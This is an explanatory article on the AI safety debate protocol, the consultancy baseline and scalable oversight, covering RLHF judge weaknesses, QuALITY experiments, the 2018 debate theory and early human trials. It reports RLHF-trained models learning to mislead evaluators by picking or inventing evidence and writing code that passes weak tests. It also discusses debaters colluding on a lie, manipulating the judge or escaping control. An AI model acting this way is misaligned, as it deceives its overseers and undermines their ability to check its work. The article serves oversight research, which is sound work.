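# AI safety via debate and the consultancy baseline: the 2018 proposal, its successors and the evidence

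## What problem are debate and consultancy meant to solve?

Debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot judge unaided. Two models, usually copies of each other, argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave consultancy its name and used it as a baseline for experiments. Both are protocols, or sets of rules that determine who speaks, in what order, what the judge sees and how each party earns its reward.

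In the usual way of training language models, the training signal can be no better than the judge who supplies it. Debate and consultancy also both respond to this weakness.

### Training on a judge's approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. Developers then adjust the original model until its outputs score highly with the reward model, which can rate far more text than any group of people could.

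The method assumes that, for many tasks, a user can evaluate an outcome more easily than produce the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. It holds for a simulated robot's backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot landed, even though hardly anyone could work its joints through the movement. It is much less likely to hold for a long policy report or a scientific argument in a field the reader does not know.

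Human ratings are also expensive, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. In RLHF the data reflect P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ given prompt x. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as substituting a proxy, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), and examines how closely the proxy matches human judgment and how its bias affects the trained model. RLAIF works well on familiar tasks. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found the two methods comparable on summarisation and dialogue, and found that the AI rater could improve a model of its own size. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using AI judges to score answers against written rubrics in fields where no automatic check exists.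 AI judges make feedback cheaper and extend it to more subjects, but this does not help a judge, human or artificial, who cannot tell a good answer from a convincing one.

With such a judge, training rewards whatever the judge approves of, and a model can gain approval by becoming more accurate or merely more persuasive. The latter is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting faults in the reward signal. It is called judge hacking when the fault is an error or bias of the judge.

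*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looks for this effect in ordinary RLHF, without prompting or training any model to deceive. It separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct (R*), whether a human evaluator approves it (R^human), and the score from the proxy used in training (R^train). Training raises R^train. If the proxy shares the evaluators' weaknesses, R^human will rise too, but R* may not change.

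In one test, a small model answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. With a reward model built from human verdicts on this kind of task, RLHF raised approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than flipping a coin. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A second reward model, trained on general user preferences, produced the same pattern with a smaller rise in the error rate. The trained model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. On programming problems, the training reward was based on a couple of simple tests, like those evaluators usually ran, and the model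 learned to write partly wrong programs that passed them.

These models had seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and the evaluators had little time. They would have caught most of the errors if they'd had an afternoon with the passage. But a judge may also fail to check an answer because the model has information the judge lacks, and in that case more time may not help.

### Scalable oversight and the origin of debate

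Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system on tasks where it knows more or reasons better than its overseer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) calls for supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Most proposals use AI systems to help the evaluator, but these may be as untrustworthy as the system being evaluated.

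One early proposal was amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones. The AI system answers those, the person combines the results into an answer to the original question, and the system trains on that answer. It can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

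Irving and colleagues write that they found debate "while trying to better understand amplification". Both methods reduce a question that humans cannot judge to smaller questions they can judge. In amplification, a person, or a model trained to imitate one, chooses the smaller questions. In debate, an opponent looks for the weak point in the argument and is rewarded for finding it.

*AI safety via debate* starts from the fact that a judge may overlook a flaw but recognise it when someone points it out. The criticism may also be mistaken, so someone must be free to answer it, and that answer may need a reply. The paper illustrates this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good. But if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two copies play to the end, the novice only has to see who has more points.

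"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes training debaters by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did. The proposal depends on the conjecture that when two equally able models argue, the one telling the truth has the advantage. Unlike Go, an argument in ordinary language has no scoring rule, so the judge alone decides who wins.

### One question under three protocols

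*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about a story in which a character named Eddie looks for uranium. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. The question is what part Teena, Eddie's friend and neighbour, plays in it. In answer A, which is correct, she joins him on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy lunch. In answer B, she joins him on a hike behind the college, where he teaches her all about isotopes.

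The table shows the information a judge would have. The debate row follows the printed transcript, and the consultancy rows show how a lone advocate could use the same quotations.

| Protocol | What the judge reads besides the question and the two answers |
|---|---|
| Direct judging | Nothing |
| Consultancy, consultant assigned B | Speeches for B, quoting Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive, and replies to the judge's questions |
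| Consultancy, consultant assigned A | Speeches for A, quoting the morning's search and the sandwiches, and replies to the judge's questions |
| Debate | Both sets of quotations and each side's attack on the other, including evidence that Eddie explained isotopes at dinner, after the hike |

Under direct judging, the judge is close to guessing, because both answers are plausible for such a story. The consultant for B can point out that Eddie does explain isotopes to Teena. Where he explains them weakens this evidence, but the consultant has no reason to mention it. The judge could ask, but would have to think of the question first. Khan and colleagues remark that a single consultant could easily find convincing quotations for either side.

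In the debate, the advocate of A raised the matter in the second round by quoting Teena's mother, who asks Eddie at dinner what a radioisotope is. The advocate of B first insisted that the hike was also a lesson, then claimed only that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence.

In these experiments, software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word, and the judge is told to trust only those. This check cannot catch B's advocate, who attaches a real conversation to the wrong scene, an error that only someone who has read the story would notice.

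The researchers chose the Teena debate as a good example, and judges did less well in other transcripts from the same collection. One consultant had to defend the false claim that a mysterious resident, Haron Gorka, was using an assumed name, when he was a visitor from another star system. The judge suspected that he was and asked about it, but the consultant never quoted the line in which a character talks of visiting star systems, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. In a debate about another story, the judge also chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, because the honest debater kept repeating a quotation that did not show which character was speaking.

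Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one unreliable expert addresses a person who cannot verify what it says. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so that the dishonesty RLHF might produce by accident is certain to appear.

### Imitating a gap that does not yet exist

Researchers want to know how people could supervise systems that surpass every human expert. Nobody could mark the results of an experiment with such a system. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested practising on models that already know more than some people. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. It had been trained on a great deal of medical text, but it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would, so the knowledge was hard to get out. In her test, which she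 called sandwiching, non-experts try to get good advice from the model without help from doctors.

The name describes the model's position, above the non-experts and below the experts. Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. The non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with its performance. The experts join only at the end, to check whether the non-experts were right to be satisfied. For their own trial, the researchers used questions with known answers in place of experts. Participants could chat freely with an unreliable assistant while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial mainly showed that the design is workable, since it counted only four participants per task. The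 researchers excluded a fifth from each group who had scored too well unaided to be considered a non-expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people without software expertise who direct a model to build programs.

Most debate experiments create the gap more directly, by hiding a text from the judge. The experts read a story, and the judge sees only their arguments and the passages the experts quote. This setup is easy to repeat, and it guarantees that the experts know something the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters as the experts, to stand in for AI systems more capable than those of 2023.

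The alternative is a capability gap, where the expert and judge see the same material but the expert reasons about it better. Researchers usually create this gap by having a weaker model judge a stronger model's arguments. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael mentions that DeepMind ran tests of this kind on exam questions, with no source hidden from the judge.

Results from settings where the judge lacks a text may not carry over to settings where the judge has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning. A debater can supply missing information by quoting the text, and a few sentences may settle the matter. If the judge cannot follow the reasoning, the debaters need to break it into steps small enough to check. Such steps may not exist for every question, and the judge may not recognise a bad one. Michael and colleagues accept that their notion of expertise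 is limited, and that its bearing on differences in reasoning or persuasive skill is unclear.

### The QuALITY dataset

Much of the evidence on debate comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions on 381 English texts. Each question has four options. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and most are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library.

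The dataset's questions were meant to be ones that a skimming reader would get wrong and a careful reader would get right. Twenty-two paid writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, wrote them and received bonuses for hard questions. Five annotators then tried each question, with 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Other annotators read the whole text without a time limit. Questions that most of the hurried readers missed form the HARD subset, almost exactly half of the total. In a separate check, the majority answer of three new readers was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

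For debate, Michael et al. and Khan et al. both took hard questions about the Gutenberg stories and kept only those on which every careful reader had agreed. They cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses scores 50% on average. Some questions are ambiguous or faulty, so the practical ceiling is a little over 90% (about 92.5%, according to Michael et al.).

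A question is "hard" here if its answer is hard to find quickly. Annotators thought that only about a quarter of the hard questions required a third of the text or more, and that nearly a fifth required just a sentence or two. Michael and colleagues removed the questions that required just a sentence or two, because one well-chosen quotation could settle them.

Fiction is useful here because general knowledge rarely reveals the answer, but the stories are freely available online and may have been in a model judge's training data. Direct judging, in which the judge sees only the question and the two options, is a check on this. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were right 48% of the time under this condition, which is about chance. Human judges were right 60% of the time, so the wording of the options may help even a reader who has never seen the story.

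## What did the 2018 debate proposal specify, claim and test?

Irving and colleagues define debate as a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob, in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

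The judge needs an instruction for choosing the winner, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The full exchange is needed only during training. Afterwards, a debater can stop once it has answered at step 2, on the assumption that practice against a strong opponent has taught it to avoid answers it cannot defend. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes a more cautious approach, in which the debate still runs when people use the system, without a human judge, and an answer is trusted only if the opponent finds no flaw in it.

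When a question comes with more material than a judge could review, such as a huge image or the whole internet, the debaters may reveal small parts of it as they argue. The parts have to be genuine, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. If an answer is a hundred pages long, the debaters can likewise show the judge only the disputed passages. To save the judge's time, developers can train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most of the debates.

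The proposal depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter, and the claim may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can and search for details the other has missed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Two liars would not be in equilibrium, because either could win more often by switching to the truth and exposing the other.

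An equilibrium is of little use if training cannot find it. The authors hope that self-play will bring the debaters close to equilibrium and keep them there. They also hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, since developers might otherwise prefer the unsafe systems. Debate does not restrict how the debaters work internally, which supports this second hope somewhat.

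### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

The paper's example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the debate ended there, Bob would win, because Bali sounds warmer. But Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence would be a bad signal for stopping, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

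A full discussion would also consider that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is currently February, and Hawaii is warm and needs no passport. These points, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies form a tree. The whole tree is the reason for the right answer, but it is too large to show anyone, so the debate follows one path through it.

A single path can be enough because both players choose their best move at each turn. If Bob's reply about the passport service defeats Alice's strongest objection to Bali, her weaker objections would presumably have failed too. A single game of Go between two professionals is informative for the same reason, even though they could have played countless others. The inference fails with weak players, since Alice may have lost only because she overlooked a better objection.

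The rules must therefore stop a debater from abandoning an earlier claim. If Alice answers the point about Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. A debater also wins by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several other arguments. In competitive debating, by contrast, debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Human judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one flaw. If Alice shows that Bob's weaker point was misleading, the judge may still side with him because his other point was moving.

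Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence are also awkward under this rule, because showing that one piece is weak proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it. They note that people often judge such arguments badly and that only experiments can show whether this works.

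### From P to PSPACE

To find out how much a judge could learn from debate in principle, the paper replaces the human judge with a program H that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

A judge who answers a question q alone computes H(q) and can solve the problems in the class P. If an expert may add one statement x, the judge can solve the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, finding a short route through fifty towns can take a very long time, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, in which a model imitates people's answers, and NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model may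 find answers that people could not find themselves but can recognise as good.

When her opponent Bob can give a reply y, Alice wins only if there is a statement x such that the judge sides with her for every y. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The holiday question has this form: there is a destination x that the judge ranks at least as high as any alternative y Bob names. The judge only has to compare two places, and Bob has to find the one that could beat Alice's choice.

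| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved that it is even larger than P.

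Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the last row of the table, which is true exactly when the answer to q is "yes". The formula defines a game in which Alice chooses the values that follow each ∃, Bob chooses those that follow each ∀, and the judge computes H at the end. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false, so the winner under optimal play reveals the answer.

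The argument relies mostly on the textbook result, whose main idea also gives a natural way to debate. A computation with little memory can run for an exponential number of steps, but a snapshot of its memory is always short. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" after T steps and gives the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob says which half is wrong. Alice gives the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after about log₂ T rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. T is at most exponential in a polynomial of the question's length, so the number of rounds is polynomial in that length.

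Debate also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can determine the winner by checking all possible debates one at a time, using only enough memory for the current one. This upper limit completes the paper's result that DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues apply the halving method to counting the primes below a large number. Suppose the number is only 16. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two figures don't add up to seven, the judge will catch her by adding them.

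| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts in the two parts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime, finds that 3 divides it, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different part of the split, but any split that adds up to a false total contains at least one false count, and Bob would have challenged that one. If she had said six at the start, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

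Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so 64 rounds are enough for the primes up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion). The judge still does nothing harder than add numbers and test whether one number is prime.

Bob has to do much more work than the judge, because he must count the primes himself to know which half contains the false count. The best method the paper cites needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, and the theorem holds despite this only because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify this as a limit of the 2018 theory, since an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win. A debater with realistic resources may even know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty part. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries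 to solve.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They infer from these results that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit what a model can learn. The limits would then come from the model's capacity and our ability to train it.

### What the second debater adds

A single expert can take a judge beyond NP, despite what the table of classes might suggest. If the judge can question the expert and choose the questions at random, the judge can also solve every problem in PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this in 1992, and complexity theorists write it as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. It is therefore not obvious why debate needs a second, opposing expert.

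The reason, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, is that Shamir's method needs a complete mathematical description of the computation. Whether a contract is fair or a plan is wise depends on human judgment, which researchers can consult but cannot write as a formula. Theorists model this judgment as an oracle, which returns answers without showing how it reached them. IP = PSPACE fails once a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, but DEBATE = PSPACE still holds.

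Suppose a conclusion depends on a thousand human judgments, and one error would reverse it. With only one expert, the judge would have to check all thousand. In a debate, the opposing debater can point to the error, and the judge checks only that judgment.

Chen and colleagues show, however, that a single expert can be enough when the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong judgments, because the judge can then check a random sample. They think many real tasks could meet this condition, for instance if several people answer each question. They also think debate's own requirements may be unrealistic: both models must have the same abilities and an incentive to argue, and one of them must be truthful.

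### Nobody has to lie

Debaters in the 2018 game choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, unlike speakers in a courtroom or debating competition, who are assigned sides. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage, because no player has the job of fooling the judge. If honesty wins, training should lead both debaters to give the answer they can best defend, and they will then compete to give the better reasons. The judge can also penalise a misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if exposing it doesn't settle the original question.

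A debater may also answer that the question cannot be settled, but it has to win that argument too. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Without this requirement, "nobody can know" would be a safe answer to everything. Developers would notice if the debaters claimed ignorance so often that the debates became useless. They would find it harder to notice a debater confidently answering a question that nobody can settle if the opponent could not show that it was unsettled.

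Most experiments don't let debaters choose their answers. In both the 2018 experiments and the tests on the QuALITY stories, the researchers assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues justify this by arguing that if the honest side wins against every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose would learn it. Assigning answers is especially useful with human debaters, who might otherwise tell the truth out of habit. However, such experiments measure whether the truth wins a contest and cannot show which answers debaters would choose themselves.

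The 2026 experiments on code and logic problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* restore part of the choice. One model proposes an answer, and a critic may agree or disagree with it.

### Debating with pixels

Language models of 2018 could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole image and take turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, who sees only the four or six pixels they reveal. The debaters cannot lie about a pixel but can choose which ones to show. The image stands for what an expert knows and the judge does not, and each pixel stands for a statement in the debate.

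The judge was a small neural network. The researchers trained it to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it so that it learned nothing from the debates. Training it together with the debaters would have required the true labels during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has such labels. The judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six.

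The debaters were not trained. A program chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. It ran 10,000 continuations for every move and could check how the judge would decide each one. The results therefore approximate what ideal debaters would do against this judge, but they do not show whether training could produce such debaters.

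One player always argued for the true digit, and the other, the liar, tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. In the main version, which the paper calls precommitment, the liar had to name a digit before the first move, and the judge then compared only the two claimed digits. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and credited the liar with a win if any of them succeeded. In the version without precommitment, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could switch digits during the game.

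| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The search is noisy, so choosing the best of nine results favours the liar. The researchers corrected for this by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the correction, the precommitment figures are slightly lower, at 83.8% and 87.7%.

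Precommitment made a large difference, particularly with four pixels. A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can switch to any wrong one that fits the pixels the judge has already seen. The order of play also mattered, because the second player can respond to the first. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but 51.0% when moving first, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

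Irving and colleagues write in the accompanying blog post that the honest player has an advantage because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. In their example, the liar claims that a 5 is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which fit a 6 well. The honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, and the easiest way to show that a digit is not an 8 would be to reveal a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

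The increase from 59.4% to 88.9% compares debate with randomly selected pixels, not with a lone persuader who picks all six. An honest persuader would probably have done better than the debate, because no opponent would have used up half the pixels, and a dishonest one would probably have done much worse than random selection. Because the experiment tested neither, it cannot separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of having the evidence selected by someone who has seen the picture. The judge's training also had not prepared it for pixels that a player picks to mislead it.

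Pixels are also unusually good evidence, since a debater cannot fake them. Leike and colleagues discussed debate as an alternative in their 2018 research agenda for reward modelling. They called the MNIST results promising but asked whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying in areas where statements are hard to check.

The authors also built a website where people could play a similar game with words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one has to lie about which it is. They can tell the judge anything and draw rectangles to indicate parts of the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel per game.

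In the paper's example, Alice honestly says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit the rest of the picture until the two disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice reveals. One pixel is enough because Bob can reveal a pixel of his own to expose any false claim Alice makes about a colour, so the judge can assume that any claims he leaves unchallenged are true.

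The pixel settles this debate because both players already agree on what its colour would mean. If Bob could accept every pixel's colour and dispute only the interpretation, no single pixel would settle it.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found lying extremely difficult. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, who needs time to invent a consistent picture. The result is hard to extend to AI debaters, because the honest player's advantage may come partly from how slowly people invent consistent details, and a capable model might invent them as fast as it reports real ones. Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment to later work.

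### What the authors worried about

Much of the paper covers ways debate could fail, beginning with the judge. People tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues answer that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity should be the only practical limit, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to judges with a good record, changing the instructions, or training people to judge. Skilled debaters would also learn to influence the bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to increase and would do harm if it is not. Researchers have since tested debate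 on judges who start with a wrong belief.

An unbiased judge may still not understand the debate. The paper gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to one inference about "functors" and "adjoints". The judge does not know what these are, but checks whether the conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept. Alice cannot switch to attacking another step, because she has said where the first mistake is.

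The authors expect this example to leave readers uneasy. A debater might include a step that looks logical but contains a hidden error. The judge may also be able to check each step but still lose track of a debate with a hundred steps. And much expert reasoning relies on concepts that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules, so the debaters may have no simple inference to reach.

Training could fail even with a good judge. Both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose once an opponent starts lying again. Developers can reduce this danger by having debaters also play against earlier versions of themselves. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained this way, though later versions did well without it. But no theory guarantees that self-play settles at an equilibrium, and there is no proof that debaters close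 to an equilibrium are nearly honest. Debaters may also use some of their capacity for debating skill, which would make them weaker than models that only learn to answer. Researchers did not train language models to debate until later, so in 2018 Irving and colleagues could only point to the success of self-play in games.

Another worry is that the halving method, which checks a long simulation by narrowing a dispute to one step, fails if each step has a random element. Alice can then choose random outcomes that favour her. If she reports a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads, Bob cannot show that any one of them is impossible, although the whole sequence is extremely unlikely.

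In this example he could count the heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a revealing statistic always exists. Fixing the random numbers in advance would restore the proof, but the debaters would then have to predict the exact course of a process that may be chaotic. The paper left the problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols that work when the human judge's answers are partly random.

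The last worry in the paper is headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest might give them less reason to manipulate the judge, but Irving and colleagues reply that nobody has a definition of honesty that training could use. Two debaters who share a reward could agree on a consistent lie, and only an opponent with something to gain would expose it. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning already teaches systems to fool their reward signals. The later finding that RLHF makes wrong answers more persuasive supports this point, but it shows only that the usual alternative to debate has the same fault.

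The danger is greatest if a debater learns to manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed in a single turn because statements are short, and that the other debater could win by pointing out the attempt. They admit that pointing it out would not help if the first successful manipulation were enough for the system to escape human control. Leike and colleagues also question whether people can judge accurately when both debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

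### Debate and amplification

Debate and amplification, the method of splitting a hard question into easier ones, correspond to two definitions of the complexity class PSPACE. Debate corresponds to defining it as the problems solvable by playing a game of polynomial length, and amplification to defining it as the problems solvable by repeatedly breaking a problem into parts, to a polynomial depth.

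Debate and amplification both need someone to produce answers, someone to choose what to examine next and someone to decide what the answers imply. In debate, Alice, Bob and the judge fill these roles in that order. In amplification, the model produces the answers, and a person or an imitation of one does the rest. Bob learns by trying to defeat Alice, so his challenges can become better than any a person would think of, whereas a model that imitates human questioners isn't trained to surpass them.

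*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* identifies the main difference between amplification and debate as who answers the smaller questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the original question answers each one, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater who is already defending a position. Amplification therefore gives the model less reason to slant its answers, but it also provides no opponent to expose a wrong answer.

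The two methods rely on similar assumptions about people. Debate requires that lying to a human judge be harder than refuting the lie, while amplification requires that lying be harder than it is for a person to think of the question that would expose the lie. Amplification's requirement is more demanding when there are very many possible questions. Debate can find the best holiday destination in two turns, because the second debater only has to name a better place if there is one. Amplification has to compare the destinations in stages, and the number of stages grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

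Developers could remove this disadvantage by training amplification's questioner to expose the answerer's inconsistencies, which would make the questioner much like Bob. They could also bring debate closer to amplification by training debaters on statements written by people.

Later work groups both methods with related approaches. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) relates them to factored cognition, a research programme in which people divide a difficult task into pieces that each take a manageable time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds recursive reward modelling, which uses RLHF to train several agents to solve simpler subproblems.

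The first evidence for amplification was as limited as the evidence for debate. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the other system needed tens of millions of solved problems. But an algorithm written for each task split the problems in place of a person, so the experiments did not show whether people could split real questions this way.

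## Can a dishonest debater win with an error nobody can find?

Debate works only if the honest side can show the judge where a false argument goes wrong. Language models argued too poorly in 2018 to be used in a test of this, so researchers at OpenAI used people instead. They discovered a kind of false argument whose faulty step neither debater can find, and much of the later theory concerns rules designed to make such arguments lose.

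### Trials with people in place of models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for trials in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. They argued that many open questions about debate concern human reasoning and bias, so researchers can study them without waiting for better models. The trials resemble the "Wizard of Oz" tests used in software design, in which a person secretly plays the computer, except that everyone in a debate trial would know the debaters were human.

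The paper repeats a worry from the 2018 proposal, that debate might strengthen a judge's biases instead of correcting them. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists to do it.

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the trials OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics debated before a judge who did not, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse answer by any means. The team also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics because the judge then had to deal with unfamiliar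 concepts.

The team first planned a statistical study. Paid online workers would read debates with statements of up to 350 characters, and the team would compare their accuracy with that of workers who read nothing or read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The single-explanation condition resembles the later consultancy baseline. The team dropped the plan partly because the workers rushed and partly because debates failed even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

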